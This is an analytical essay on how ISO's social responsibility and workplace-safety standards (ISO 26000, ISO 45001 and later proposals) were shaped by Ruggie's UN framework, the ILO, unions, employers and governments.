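The draft of March 2008 already had a chapter on human rights, but Atler found its account of organisations' duties confused. Organisations were to support, respect, promote and advance rights, without any ranking of these duties. States had the "primary" duty, but the drafters did not explain what duties that left for others. The drafters used "sphere of influence", roughly the people and organisations a company can affect, to set the limits of its responsibility.

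Ruggie presented his framework in April. Under it, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by others, including companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means acting with due diligence to avoid infringing them. Victims need better access to a remedy, through the courts or otherwise. The UN Human Rights Council, whose members are governments, welcomed the framework unanimously. The ISO experts decided to align their text with it, and a revised draft came out on 2 June. The table uses wording that Atler quotes or describes.

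| Subject | Earlier drafts | Published standard, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| What an organisation owes | March 2008: support, respect, promote and advance rights | A "baseline responsibility" to respect rights; it may choose, or face pressure, to do more |
| Sphere of influence | October 2006: support and respect rights "within their sphere of influence" | A way to see "the extent of its opportunities to support human rights" |
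| Due diligence | No section | A section based directly on Ruggie's framework |
| Complaints | No section | A section on resolving grievances, following Ruggie's criteria |
| Complicity in abuses by others | July 2007: authorising, tolerating or knowingly ignoring them | Legal and non-legal meanings, with direct, beneficial and silent forms |

The change would affect, for example, a mining company that is the largest taxpayer in a country whose police jail journalists. If responsibility follows influence, the company ought to press the government on the journalists' behalf. Under Ruggie's approach, it first has to find out whether its own activities or business relationships contribute to abuses. It would be responsible for acting if the same police guarded its mine and beat protesters there. It could speak up for the journalists, but its tax payments alone would not oblige it to.

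The dates support Atler's claim that Ruggie's framework caused the change. The text had no section on due diligence in March but had one in June, with wording taken from the framework. Her claim about complicity is weaker. She writes that earlier drafts covered only its legal forms, but a passage she quotes from July 2007 already noted that most people understand complicity more broadly than the law does. Industry experts had tried to delete the idea, and arguments over its legal definition had blocked agreement. Ruggie's report probably gave the drafters an authority to cite for a view that some of them already held.

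Some changes had nothing to do with the UN envoy. Experts expanded the advice on vulnerable groups, a subject the framework gave little emphasis. The June revision also dropped two sections, one of which advised organisations to put the rights of individuals at the centre of their decisions.

"Align with Ruggie" became a standard argument in the meetings, and it could settle a dispute or defeat a proposal. Atler explains that experts suspected each other of hidden agendas but saw the framework as neutral. Industry's support for it also persuaded people who had not wanted a human rights chapter. Companies had another reason to like the framework, which Atler does not stress. Respecting rights is less demanding than promoting and advancing them, and the June draft removed most of the broader duties. Later drafts restored some of them as additional steps an organisation could take.

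### Ruggie objects to wording that NGOs had won

Outside the human rights chapter, NGOs had obtained a broader concept of sphere of influence than Ruggie's. The five-month ballot on the enquiry draft opened on 14 September 2009 (ISO, 2009), and Ruggie wrote to ISO about the concept that November. In his *Note on ISO 26,000 Guidance Draft Document*, Ruggie (2009) welcomed the human rights chapter but objected to a sentence elsewhere in the draft: "Generally, the responsibility for exercising influence increases with the ability to influence."

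The UN envoy had two main reasons for opposing a rule that would make a company responsible for every organisation over which it has some leverage. In many cases the company has neither caused nor contributed to the harm. The rule would also invite manipulation, since a government could neglect its own duties in the hope that public pressure would make a company take them on.

Stepan Wood urged the working group to reject this advice. *In Defence of the Sphere of Influence* (Wood, 2010) argued that responsibility based on influence matches public expectations, builds on ISO's environmental standards and is compatible with due diligence. Wood also pointed out that Ruggie himself had introduced the concept to this field through the UN Global Compact.

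At the last meeting, in Copenhagen in May 2010, the group tried to accommodate Ruggie. Atler considers the human rights chapter fully consistent with Ruggie's framework and the other chapters only partly so. Wood (2011), in *The Meaning of 'Sphere of Influence' in ISO 26000*, found the published text ambivalent about whether leverage alone creates responsibility, so a reader cannot be sure what the mining company should do under the standard. The experts also extended due diligence from human rights to every subject in the standard.

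### The agreements with the Global Compact and the OECD

Ruggie had no agreement with ISO. The UN Global Compact and the OECD each had one, but with weaker terms than the ILO's. Ward compared the texts and found that under the ILO's memorandum the guidance "will be" fully consistent with ILO standards, while under the Compact's it only "needs to be" consistent.

The organisations' rights to take part also differed. The Compact had a guaranteed place in the group that advised the chair on strategy. The OECD could take part fully, but under rules that the working group set. In 2007 SOMO told NGOs that the Compact's agreement gave it no more rights than any other liaison organisation, which overlooks its place in the chair's advisory group. SOMO added that the ILO's agreement probably mattered much more to NGOs. Many civil society groups also doubted that the Compact was very useful.

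The chapter adopted the Compact's division of complicity into three forms. But the Compact also used its position to defend its own prominence. In June 2009 its director, Georg Kell, asked ISO to remove it from the annex of voluntary schemes, complaining that the draft did not give "the world's foremost social responsibility initiative" the recognition it deserved.

### Governments against borrowed treaty language

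NGO experts wanted companies to meet a minimum standard drawn from international law, even in countries whose own laws fall short of it. Several governments objected. China insisted that national law must always come first, while the United States objected to private experts restating treaties. Experts act in a personal capacity, but a government official's position can still count as evidence of what that state accepts as law. Enough such evidence from enough states can create customary international law, which binds states without a treaty.

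In May 2008, Washington asked 15 of its embassies to raise its concerns about the March draft with their host governments. The US State Department's *Demarche Request* (2008), an unclassified cable, objected that the drafters had shifted states' human rights duties onto organisations that are not proper subjects of human rights law. It warned that replacing "government" with "organization" in such rules could be "nonsensical". In another cable, which the news site Scoop republished, US diplomats reported that a British official had said his government shared the concerns. The June draft partly met the objection by separating states' duties from those of organisations. But in October the US Trade Representative wrote to Sweden's trade minister that the text still contained many mischaracterisations of international law.

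Chinese embassies also tried to persuade national standards bodies to stop the text from reaching the enquiry stage, Ward reported in a May 2009 article for Reuters Events. About two-thirds of the delegations voted to go ahead.

The central dispute was over a principle of "respect for international norms of behaviour". Some experts proposed telling organisations to follow best practice, and others wanted to list the main voluntary codes. At the Santiago meeting in September 2008, the group reached a fragile agreement to define these norms by reference to customary law, generally accepted legal principles and agreements that nearly all states recognise. Ward, who supported limits on the standard's reach into public policy, thought the result important but nearly impossible to apply without legal training.

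The principle does not require organisations to break the law. Suppose a clothing company operates where the law bars women from supervising men. It should follow the international norm of equal treatment as far as it can, for instance by paying women equally and promoting them into any post the law allows. If the consequences of not following the norm are serious, it should, where feasible, review its relationships in the country. It should also look for legitimate ways to press for a change in the law, and avoid complicity in other organisations' violations.

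In Copenhagen, China proposed a principle of "respect for difference" that would have taken precedence over this one. The group refused, but added a sentence advising users to consider cultural, political and legal diversity "while being consistent with international norms of behaviour". China voted for the standard, and Ward thinks the sentence may have been decisive.

The United States got some of what it wanted. The published standard includes the disclaimer on trade rules and a statement that it should not be cited as evidence of how customary law is evolving. But in Copenhagen the American expert opposed the text on precaution, the principle that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious environmental damage. The chairs recorded one government's sustained opposition and declared sufficient consensus anyway, and the United States voted against the standard.

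### What NGOs lacked compared with unions

Workers' delegates vote in the ILO, so unions ran much less risk of it opposing them on a labour question than NGOs did with Ruggie. He held consultations around the world, but NGOs had no vote on his framework and could not stop him from attacking wording they had won. "Align with Ruggie" was therefore useful to NGOs only where he agreed with them.

The lack of a formal right of review hurt Ruggie more than the NGOs. ISO had to ask for the ILO's backing before sending out each draft, whereas Ruggie had to send a letter after the draft had gone to the members for a vote. With the ILO's rights, he could have objected eleven months earlier, to the committee draft of December 2008, and the broader idea of sphere of influence might not have survived in any chapter.

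The NGOs' clearest loss was the reference to sexual orientation, which the group replaced with "personal relationships" after Arab states opposed it. A formal right of review might not have saved it, because the main human rights treaties behind Ruggie's framework do not name sexual orientation and more than 70 countries then outlawed same-sex relations.

NGOs got strong text on due diligence, grievances and the baseline responsibility without any formal agreement, because the experts chose to defer to Ruggie. They were also lucky that his framework appeared in April 2008, five months before the Santiago meeting, where the text advanced from working draft to committee draft (ISO, 2008). From then on, national bodies commented on the text directly, and adding two new sections would have meant reopening it with governments already trying to stop it.

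## ISO 45001: the dispute over a workplace safety standard

In March 2018 ISO published ISO 45001, a standard on how an organisation should manage health and safety at work. It covers the routines by which an employer looks for hazards, deals with them, checks the results and corrects mistakes, but it doesn't set limits on things like factory noise or scaffold height. Unlike ISO 26000, it allows employers to be certified. ISO had first taken up the idea more than twenty years before publication and then handed it to the ILO. The ILO asked ISO to leave the subject alone, unions and employers' organisations both opposed the project, and national bodies twice voted down a draft.

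### How the subject went to the ILO

ISO held an international workshop on safety management systems in Geneva in 1996. The workshop concluded that ISO should stop working on the subject and that the ILO was a better place for it, according to ILO (2001), the report of a later meeting of experts. ISO dropped its plans in early 1997. ICEM (2000), a news release from the international federation of chemical, energy and mine workers' unions, attributes the decision to the ILO's tripartite structure.

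Companies and standards bodies remained interested, and individual countries continued with their own standards. *Will ILO Take the Lead on OSH Management Systems?*, an article in the American trade magazine EHS Today, pointed out that ISO existed to prevent such variety. In early 2000 the British Standards Institution (BSI) asked ISO's members to reopen the subject. BSI proposed a standard that could not be used for certification, and argued that ISO would respond to the market faster than a partnership with the ILO could. A group representing multinational companies joined BSI in declaring the ILO unsuitable because of its "scope and membership".

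The unions campaigned for a no vote, and ISO's members rejected the proposal. IndustriALL's union notice *ISO Health And Safety Grab Voted Down* presents the result as a victory for the campaign. But national bodies with their own schemes also had reasons to vote no, so it is uncertain how much the campaign affected the result.

The ILO finished its own text in April 2001, at a nine-day meeting of 21 experts. Governments appointed seven, and the ILO chose seven after consulting employers and seven after consulting workers. The workers' experts brought a complete rewrite of the section on worker participation. The meeting used it as the basis for discussion, although the employers disliked the idea of workers' representatives from outside the company. The experts agreed that workers and their representatives should have time and resources to take part, and that employers should provide free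 protective equipment.

The workers' side also lost some arguments. The meeting refused to refer to any ILO convention in the ILO's guidelines or to require that the national institution in charge be tripartite. It also removed the term "non-governmental organisation", partly because readers in some countries might take it to mean a pressure group.

### Why free guidelines lost to a paid certificate

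The ILO's *Guidelines on occupational safety and health management systems* (2001), usually called ILO-OSH 2001, are voluntary. The ILO expected each country to write national guidelines based on them, and then special versions for groups such as small firms. *ILO's standard goes global*, an article in the American trade magazine ISHN, reports that Vietnam published a translation in March 2002 and that Malaysia planned a national standard based on the text.

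BSI had meanwhile led the development of a private alternative, OHSAS 18001, which first appeared in 1999. IOE's *Fact Sheet for Business* (2013), written for employers, explains that the standard grew out of demand for certification at a time when competing national and commercial schemes were confusing the market.

Employers cannot get a certificate for following the ILO's guidelines, and this matters when they bid for work. Suppose a railway asks the construction companies bidding to build a bridge how they manage safety. A company with an OHSAS certificate can attach it to the bid, but one that uses the ILO's guidelines can only describe what it does, and the railway must either believe it or send its own inspectors. Robertson (2018), in *ISO 45001*, a guide that the ETUC published for workplace safety representatives, calls the lack of a certificate the main difference between the ILO's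 guidelines and ISO 45001. Hugh Robertson was the senior health and safety officer of the TUC, the British unions' federation.

OHSAS 18001 also suited companies because they could align it with the ISO standards on quality and the environment that they already used, and a company that introduced all three together could save money. The experts at the ILO in 2001 had thought it a major advantage that countries could adapt the ILO text to local conditions, whereas ISO used a single standard everywhere. A multinational customer comparing suppliers in five countries is likely to prefer the single standard.

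Money also played a part. When some experts asked for documents to help people apply the guidelines, ILO officials replied that there was no budget for another tripartite meeting in the next few years, and the meeting decided that such documents were unnecessary. Certification firms and consultants, by contrast, earn money whenever an employer adopts a certifiable standard, so they have a strong reason to promote one. The fact sheet from the IOE, which represents employers, lists consultancies that "recognise a major business opportunity" as one of the three business interests in the debate.

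More than 500,000 sites held ISO 45001 certificates in 2023, but some had switched from BSI's standard, which ISO's replaced. Companies with the old certificate had three years to move to the new one. The count therefore overstates how many employers ISO itself persuaded to get certified, but it also shows how large a market the ILO had left to others.

### ISO starts again in 2013

The ILO's Governing Body, which represents governments, employers and workers, asked ISO in 2007 not to develop a standard on safety management. BSI proposed one anyway in 2013, this time with requirements that employers could be certified against. The ILO objected again in a letter dated 26 February 2013, arguing that the field was outside ISO's competence.

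ISO sent the ILO's letter to its members along with the proposal and a reply from its secretary-general, Rob Steele. ISHN's *International Labour Organization expresses concerns with an ISO occupational health and safety* reprints the reply, though it introduces it as the ILO's own letter. Steele made three arguments:

- Only governments make regulations, and they can choose whether to use an ISO standard. ISO's standards on food safety and medical devices had helped governments that already regulated those fields.
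- ISO was competent to deal with labour questions, because its members could bring in the right experts. ISO 26000 had involved both labour and government.
- ISO is independent, so only its members could decide whether to enter a field. Holding back a proposal because an outside organisation disagreed would break ISO's own procedures.

The second argument used the ILO's earlier help against it. ISO had been able to write credibly about labour in ISO 26000 largely because the ILO supplied the content and guarded it. Three years after publication, ISO was citing that standard as evidence that it could handle such subjects. Unions that lend an organisation credibility for one standard should expect it to use that credibility to justify work on subjects they would rather it left alone.

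The third argument was harder to answer. Nobody had given the ILO the right to stop ISO from publishing voluntary documents. In June 2013, after national bodies voted largely in favour, ISO's technical management board set up a project committee with BSI as its secretariat, 38 participating countries and 14 observers.

### A weaker agreement

The ILO signed an agreement with ISO later in 2013. Public Services International, the federation of public service unions, describes two conditions: no ISO standard should conflict with international labour standards, and the ILO should participate effectively in the process. The agreement looks like the 2005 memorandum, but the ILO was in a weaker position from the start.

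ISO had put the proposal to its members over the ILO's objection, so the ILO was negotiating over a project it had failed to prevent, whereas its cooperation had been a condition of the work on ISO 26000. Unlike the 2005 memorandum, which had no end date, the new agreement was a pilot. The two organisations renewed it for a year in 2014, and the ILO had to decide again in 2015.

The two texts also set different tests. The memorandum had required full consistency with ILO standards, while a ban on conflict is a weaker requirement, at least on a narrow reading. For example, if an ILO text required employers to pay for workers' helmets and the ISO draft required helmets without mentioning who pays, the draft would fall below the ILO's minimum, but ISO could argue that the two did not conflict.

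An ordinary project committee developed ISO 45001, without the six stakeholder categories used for ISO 26000. The ILO later complained that this model "does not permit effective participation of representative organizations".

By early 2015 Public Services International thought the agreement had failed. It complained that the ILO's delegation, which included trade unionists, was too small to cover task groups that met at the same time, and that ISO's editors could alter the sense of a passage without explaining why. It also said the drafters were ignoring Convention 135 on workers' representatives, which ISO had used as the source for its definition of labour in the ISO 26000 process. Public Services International opposed the project, but its complaint about the delegation's size fits what other groups say about their experience in standards committees.

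### What unions objected to

The unions' main complaint was that the ILO, where workers have a vote, should set safety rules. In *ISO is failing the standard test* (2014), Sharan Burrow, then the ITUC's general secretary, wrote that ISO was well aware of the ILO's earlier objections and called the draft "far from good". The unions also worried that private certification firms would create a second system of compliance alongside the state's labour inspectors.

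Critics also faulted the drafts for not requiring employers to pay for protective equipment or training. A worker who has to buy her own respirator may buy a cheap one or go without. A worker who has to train on her day off may not attend, and her employer can still report that training was available.

Worker participation was the second point of dispute. The drafts referred to consulting workers, but unions wanted workers to choose their own representatives. Otherwise a manager could pick an obliging employee, ask their opinion and record that workers had been consulted.

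The European Trade Union Institute, the unions' research centre in Brussels, also opposed the draft. ISHN's *European unions say proposed OSH standard would scapegoat workers* sums up its objection in the headline. For example, when a worker loses a finger in an unguarded machine, an investigator can conclude that he ignored the procedure, and the employer sends him on a course, or the investigator can ask why the machine had no guard. Unions call the first approach behavioural safety and dislike it because it leaves the hazard in place.

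### Two failed ballots

The committee voted on its draft in October 2014. By Public Services International's count, 47 national bodies took part: 11 voted yes, 18 voted yes with comments, 17 voted no and one presumably abstained. The 29 yes votes were 63 per cent of the 46 cast, short of the two-thirds the draft needed. It would have passed if two of the opponents had voted yes.

The 17 included the national bodies of France, Germany, Japan, India, Sweden, Russia and the United States. The European Trade Union Institute called the result "a battle won by the unions". ITUC had campaigned for it, and because the margin was only two votes, even a modest effect would have been enough to decide it. But employers' organisations also opposed the project, and the vote count does not show whose arguments persuaded each country.

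The ILO's Governing Body was due to decide on 27 March 2015 whether to renew the pilot agreement. Public Services International said that if the ILO stayed, it might end up associated with a standard it could not accept. If the ILO left, the federation said, ISO could still finish the standard, but the result would be "tainted by the ILO pull-out". The federation wanted the ILO to leave and write a new standard of its own.

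The ILO continued to take part. A revised committee draft won more than 75 per cent approval in June 2015, according to ISHN's *International workplace safety standard moves forward* (2015). In September, senior people from both organisations met in Geneva and, according to ISO's *Workplace safety standard gets expert treatment* (2015), resolved the comments.

The unions were still dissatisfied when the enquiry draft came out in February 2016. The ITUC told its affiliates that the draft threatened progress on health and safety and should not pass without further amendment. Public Services International asked its affiliates to press for a no vote. The draft failed that May.

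This time the draft won more than 66 per cent of the votes, according to *What consequences of the negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard?* (2016) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks across Europe. It must therefore have failed because more than a quarter of all votes were against it, which meant that a minority of countries had forced the committee to go back to work.

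In June 2016, 114 experts met in Mississauga, Canada, to consider about 3,000 comments. They discussed the ILO's objections as a block and argued at length over who counts as a worker and whether to say outright that legal requirements come first. They chose to prepare a second enquiry draft rather than settle for a technical report, which has less authority than a standard.

Members approved that draft in July 2017, but employers were still unhappy with it. In *Three important ISO developments* (2017), IOE called the text "problematic" and urged its members to attend the last drafting meeting, in Malaysia that September, to make it more acceptable to companies.

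The committee had six days at that meeting to deal with 1,627 comments. EUROGIP's *The home stretch for ISO 45001?* (2017) describes the procedure it used. Each expert could propose one item, which the group took up only if more than 66 per cent of the experts voted to discuss it. The group then changed the text only if two-thirds agreed. This was efficient, but it put a small group with strong views at a severe disadvantage. A union expert, who would have spoken for a whole stakeholder category in the ISO 26000 process, here needed the votes of two-thirds of a room full of consultants, company specialists and staff of national bodies just to open a discussion.

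The final ballot closed on 25 January 2018. EUROGIP's *The ISO 45001 standard will be published on 12 March 2018* (2018) gives the result as 62 votes in favour, four against and nine abstentions. France, India, Spain and Turkey voted no. Of the 17 national bodies that had opposed the 2014 draft, only France, India and Spain opposed the final text, and Poland abstained. France also decided not to adopt the text as a French standard.

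### What the unions gained

Public Services International (2016) listed faults in the first enquiry draft. Robertson's guide, from two years later, describes the published standard, so the two documents can be compared point by point.

| Fault in the 2016 draft, according to Public Services International | Published standard, according to Robertson |
|---|---|
| No right for workers to leave work that puts them in serious and imminent danger | Employers must make workers aware that they can leave |
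| Safety committees appear only in a note and in the guidance | Top management must support committees, but need not have one |
| Employers need not pay for protective equipment | No change |
| Employers decide what to tell workers about safety | Employers must report relevant audit results to workers and to any representatives they have |
| Employers alone decide which parts of the organisation the system covers | Employers still decide, but the guidance advises against leaving out areas that affect safety |

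Unions also made gains on worker participation, which ISO 45001 covers much more fully than OHSAS 18001 did. Employers must have a process for consulting workers, and any representatives they have, when developing, planning and running the management system. They must provide the time, training and resources for this, remove obstacles to participation, and protect workers who report accidents from reprisals. Robertson tells union representatives that an employer cannot get a certificate without fully involving the workforce.

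Some of the text also addresses the fear about blame. Employers must try to eliminate a hazard before they turn to training or protective equipment, and they must adapt work to workers. Robertson suggests using that last requirement against behavioural safety programmes. Employers must also consider workload, working hours and bullying when they look for hazards.

The standard never uses the word "union", and it does not require employers to have worker representatives of any kind. Robertson points out that unions would not have wanted such a requirement unless it specified union representatives, because managers would have appointed their own. The unions got something close to a compromise in a note, which says that an employer's legal obligations include collective agreements and the rules that determine who represents workers. An employer therefore cannot ignore a union contract, but in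 a country without such rules it can consult whomever it likes.

The standard does not require free training either. This matters little in the European Union, because the law already makes employers pay for both training and equipment, and ISO 45001 requires employers to obey national law. The omission hurts workers in countries with weak laws, whom an international minimum would have helped most.

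How much credit the ILO deserves for the gains is unclear. Its objections were discussed at greatest length in Mississauga, right after national bodies had voted the draft down, and the right to leave dangerous work entered the text after that vote. The vote probably gave the ILO's comments more weight than the agreement alone had. In the ISO 26000 process, unions had relied on ISO's need for the ILO. By 2013, BSI's standard had been selling for over a decade, so ISO could count on customers whether or not the ILO approved, which weakened the ILO's bargaining position.

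### The case for the standard

ISO justifies the standard by the number of people it might protect. It put the annual toll in 2015 at more than 2.3 million deaths from workplace injuries and diseases, and over 300 million non-fatal accidents. BSI presents ISO 45001 as a way to make safety part of everyday business. The standard shares its structure with ISO's other management standards, so a company can run one system for quality, the environment and safety.

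Employers who want a certificate can make the practical argument that a supplier exporting to several countries may need several audits if each country has its own scheme. The IOE never opposed management systems themselves, but it wanted any international standard to fit the existing ones, reflect more than consultants' interests and leave certification optional. It supported a role for the ILO partly because employers, too, help to govern the ILO. Certification is only formally optional when customers insist on it, so the IOE got less than it asked for on that point.

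Certification firms can say that they check employers from outside, which the ILO's guidelines do not provide for. An auditor first reviews the employer's system and lists what is missing, then returns to see whether it works, and then visits every year. The certification firm can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Robertson, who shares the unions' doubts, concedes that ISO 45001 emphasizes continual improvement more than official British guidance does. Critics say that guidance concentrates too much on meeting legal requirements.

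Auditors examine the management system more than its results, so an employer does not automatically lose its certificate over a poor accident record, although an auditor should ask about it. Auditors also check that the employer has a process for assessing whether it obeys the law, rather than testing this themselves. A multinational could therefore build its system around the law of its home country, hold a valid certificate and still break the law in other countries.

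ISO's brochure for the new standard describes "solid agreement" from the outset that the world needed it as soon as possible. It names the ILO, ITUC and the IOE as organisations whose representatives worked with the experts. Readers would not guess that the ILO had asked ISO to leave the subject alone or that ITUC and the IOE had opposed the project. One risk of joining a process to limit the damage is that the organisation running it can list its critics as contributors.

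### A revision without an agreement with the ILO

The 2013 agreement and the 2005 memorandum have both ended. Both were easy to end because the first ran for a year at a time and the second had a notice clause. The ILO lost more when the memorandum ended, because the memorandum had also covered any later revision of ISO 26000. When the French standards body proposed such a revision, the ILO advised national bodies in May 2020 to decline it, and described its own special status in the past tense.

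ISO decided at the end of 2023 to revise ISO 45001, and work began in mid-2024. In April 2024, European unions adopted a resolution, ETUC's *Trade unions and the world of standardisation* (2024), which calls for the ILO and ISO to negotiate a new agreement. The two earlier agreements set conditions for ISO's work on labour. The new one would go further and "limit/stop" the growing number of ISO standards on social and ethical questions that belong to the ILO and to unions.

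The revision went ahead on the usual schedule. The committee issued a first draft in July 2025 and a second in January 2026, according to *The most important facts about the revision of ISO 45001*, by the German certification firm DQS. The ballot on the enquiry draft was due to run from 16 June to 8 September 2026, according to *ISO 45001 revision update*, by the certifier LRQA. DNV, another certifier, expects ISO to publish the new edition in the second half of 2027.

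The draft takes ISO further into subjects on which unions negotiate. DNV's *Draft version of ISO 45001 released* lists several changes: more emphasis on well-being and workforce diversity, new requirements on occupational health, tighter control of outside suppliers, and a process for bringing people back to work after an injury or illness. At the ILO in 2001, workers' experts asked for the guidelines to include rehabilitation programmes, but several employers' experts and the government experts answered that rehabilitation was usually a matter for social security systems. Twenty-five years later, ISO proposes to set requirements for employers on the return to work, through a committee in which unions have no vote.

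## Standards stopped before drafting, 2020–2021

Unions and employers' organisations argued over ISO 45001 for five years but could not prevent its publication. Objections to a standard's subject are more likely to succeed before drafting begins, as in 1997, when ISO withdrew from workplace safety.

Between February 2020 and September 2021, European unions opposed three new proposals about how companies treat people, and ISO set all three aside. Much of the evidence comes from ETUC, which campaigned against all three and has an incentive to credit its own campaigns. Documents from ISO's members and from employers provide some of the rest, and in one case show that ETUC's side lost the vote.

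### A workshop agreement on "humane entrepreneurship"

In February 2020 the national standards bodies of China, Japan and South Korea asked ISO for a workshop agreement with guidelines on "humane entrepreneurship". A workshop agreement is a quick alternative to a standard, written by the participants in an open workshop without a committee or a ballot of ISO's full membership. ISO's technical management board must first approve the workshop. ETUC doubted that the guidelines would be useful, thought they raised many concerns for unions, and asked its member unions to work for a no vote. In April, ISO's central secretariat told ETUC that the proposal had failed.

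ETUC concluded that unions can influence ISO if they act early and together. Unions may have influenced the board here, but ETUC's account includes neither the votes nor the board's reasons, and the board also turns down such proposals for ordinary reasons. In June 2021 it rejected a workshop on terms for exhibition stands because an existing committee could do the work, and postponed a Chinese one on selling by live stream because its scope was unclear. *第81回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告* (Saruhashi, 2021), a report on that meeting by Japan's board member, records both decisions. The board then had 15 members, and only four, from Britain, France, Germany and Norway, came from countries with ETUC member unions. If the board was similar a year earlier, ETUC could have put direct pressure on about a quarter of the voting members.

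### A committee that most voters wanted

A much larger proposal reached ISO's members on 22 April 2020. In *Social Responsibility (SR)* (2020), the French standards body AFNOR asked for a permanent committee on the subject to revise ISO 26000, write standards on putting it into practice, and write others on single issues such as education or community involvement. AFNOR argued that the ten-year-old guide took no account of newer ideas such as the circular economy, in which companies reuse materials instead of discarding them. It warned that if ISO left the guide unchanged, ISO would lose credibility to the OECD and to the Global Reporting Initiative, which publishes rules for company reports on social and environmental matters.

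AFNOR promised to again involve the six stakeholder categories from ISO 26000. It also listed about forty outside organisations and schemes as possible partners, including Amnesty International and the Rainforest Alliance. It left out the ILO, the ITUC and the IOE.

Sweden's national body had proposed a similar committee in 2017, and ITUC and IOE (2017) jointly wrote to ISO to oppose it. IOE called the committee a "terrible proposal" and asked its members to lobby their national standards bodies before the vote that October. ISO still had no such committee when AFNOR tried to create one.

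Several organisations objected before the ballot closed on 15 July 2020. The ILO wrote to ISO, and ITUC and the IOE issued a joint statement asking the national bodies to decline the proposal. In a letter from the United States Council for International Business (USCIB, 2020), seven American business associations urged the American standards body, ANSI, to vote no. Four human rights organisations wrote to ISO's secretary-general. IHRB lists them as itself, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the European Coalition for Corporate Justice and Shift.

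They did not win the ballot. According to Saruhashi, 38 national bodies voted in favour, 14 voted against and 16 abstained. Excluding abstentions, 73 per cent voted yes, more than the two-thirds a proposal needs inside an existing committee.

Because of the subject's history, ISO's secretariat then decided not to put the proposal to a vote of the technical management board. The board discussed it instead and set up a task force, which considered the comments from outside organisations and a routine review in which ISO confirmed ISO 26000 unchanged. In June 2021 the board resolved not to create the committee for the time being. Anyone proposing one in future must consult the board first.

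The resolution was much narrower than ETUC's announcement, which said ISO had decided "not to engage in new social oriented standardisation work". At the same meeting, the board followed a Canadian proposal and set up an advisory group on environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria, which investors use to judge companies. Canada's national body had complained that there were too many competing ESG standards and certificates, and it wanted ISO to set a direction.

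### The ILO's case against a normal committee

The ILO made the most thorough argument against AFNOR's committee, in a statement dated 4 May 2020. Guy Ryder, then the ILO's director-general, sent it to ISO's secretary-general on 8 May. His covering letter, copied to the heads of the IOE and ITUC, asked ISO to circulate the statement before the vote (Ryder, 2020). The 2005 memorandum had required ISO to send its members any ILO objection to a draft on social responsibility, but by 2020 the ILO could only ask ISO to circulate its objections.

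The ILO reasoned that people trust ISO 26000 because almost all of it comes from texts that representative bodies had already negotiated, such as international labour conventions. An ordinary ISO committee, where unions and employers' organisations have no vote and the experts do not answer to the groups affected, might depart from those texts. Companies and governments would then face conflicting guidance, and the ISO standard would lose legitimacy.

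In the statement, the ILO called the special process behind ISO 26000 "a half measure". Some national bodies had let each stakeholder group elect its expert, while others had assigned people to a group whether or not they represented it. The ILO wanted groups to choose their own representatives in any revision. It also noted that the body ISO had set up to follow the guide after publication had recommended revising it only with the same balance of participants as before. AFNOR's promise to involve the six stakeholder categories met part of what the ILO wanted, but AFNOR did not offer them a vote or a say in who represented them.

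The ILO ended by applying ISO 26000 to ISO. Under that guide, organisations should take responsibility for the effects of their decisions, and the ILO pointed out that damage to decent work would be one of those effects.

The argument is strong for labour but weaker for other subjects. A committee updating the advice on waste or sustainable finance would rarely touch an ILO convention, so the risk of contradicting one is small. The ILO's objection to ISO's voting rules would also apply to every future revision, however modest, and a guide that nobody may revise will eventually be out of date. This supports AFNOR's case for revision, although its plan went well beyond an update.

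### Human resources and the consultants

In summer 2021 ISO's committee on human resource management, TC 260, circulated a draft business plan that included a management system standard. Such a standard would have described how an organisation recruits, develops and deploys its staff, and auditors could probably have assessed employers against it.

ETUC opposed the item together with the IOE and BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation. They argued that it could interfere with how companies manage staff and with social dialogue, the negotiations and consultations between employers and unions. Without needing a ballot, they spent several weeks talking to committee members, especially those from countries where social dialogue in the European sense is unfamiliar. ETUC describes the committee as "dominated by HR consultants", who could expect to earn money from such a standard.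 In September 2021 the committee adopted the plan without the item.

### Why employers sided with unions

Employers joined the unions in opposing the social responsibility committee and the human resources standard, partly for the same reasons. In their joint statement of May 2020, ITUC and the IOE said that ISO's small expert groups suit discrete technical issues, but that human rights need truly representative processes. They also objected that ISO would be privatising social rules, since it sells its standards while the ILO and the UN give theirs away. Employers would also lose influence if labour questions moved from the ILO to ISO.

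In their own submissions, employers stressed cost. USCIB told ANSI that a certifiable version of ISO 26000 would greatly increase companies' audit costs and reduce respect for human rights to box-ticking. It said the drafters had "carefully and painstakingly negotiated" the ban on certification. Small Business Standards' *SMEs oppose proposal to create a new ISO committee on social responsibility* (2020) raised the same worry for smaller firms. AFNOR had proposed guidance, but the IOE had warned in 2017 that a permanent committee could later produce certifiable standards.

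The objectors disagreed about what should happen instead. Unions wanted the ILO to make the rules, while many employers wanted few new rules from anybody. In *The ISO initiative on social responsibility will harm not help*, Thorns, deputy secretary-general of the IOE, set out its position that companies needed to apply existing standards and that new ones from ISO were not needed. In its 2017 notice, the IOE had even listed an ILO programme on global supply chains among the initiatives that risked placing unfair expectations on business.

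The human rights groups were even further from the employers. They told ISO that a revision would distract governments from laws requiring companies to check for abuses (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *B&HR organisations express concern ISO 26000 reopening could undermine mandatory due diligence*, 2020). USCIB, by contrast, praised ISO 26000 for leaving companies flexible. These groups could all ask ISO to stop, but they could hardly have agreed on what a new standard should require.

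The unions therefore cannot take sole credit for these two results. By ETUC's account, they acted without employers only on humane entrepreneurship, which had the lowest stakes and the thinnest evidence. Nor was an alliance with employers enough to stop a standard, since unions and the IOE had both opposed ISO 45001 and lost. ISO went ahead with that standard in 2013, despite the ILO's objection, because ISO's members wanted it. In 2020 a majority again wanted the work to proceed, but ISO held back.

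The most likely reason is that ISO had more to lose in 2020. Demand already existed for ISO 45001, whereas ISO 26000 is not a certifiable standard and its standing depended on the organisations that were objecting. Saruhashi mentions risks that the task force had identified, but does not say whose comments had the most influence. An alliance appears to have produced this result, with the ILO providing authority and employers providing access to national bodies that unions find hard to persuade.

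### How long the blocks held

The block on the human resources standard lasted about a year. Genorma, an online catalogue of standards, shows that TC 260 registered a management system standard as a new project on 8 September 2022. ISO published it in June 2026 as ISO 30201, which sets requirements for managing "the attraction, development and deployment of workers", according to ISO's *Human resources management systems* (2026). Unions and employers had delayed the standard by removing it from one business plan, but nothing prevented the committee from putting it back.

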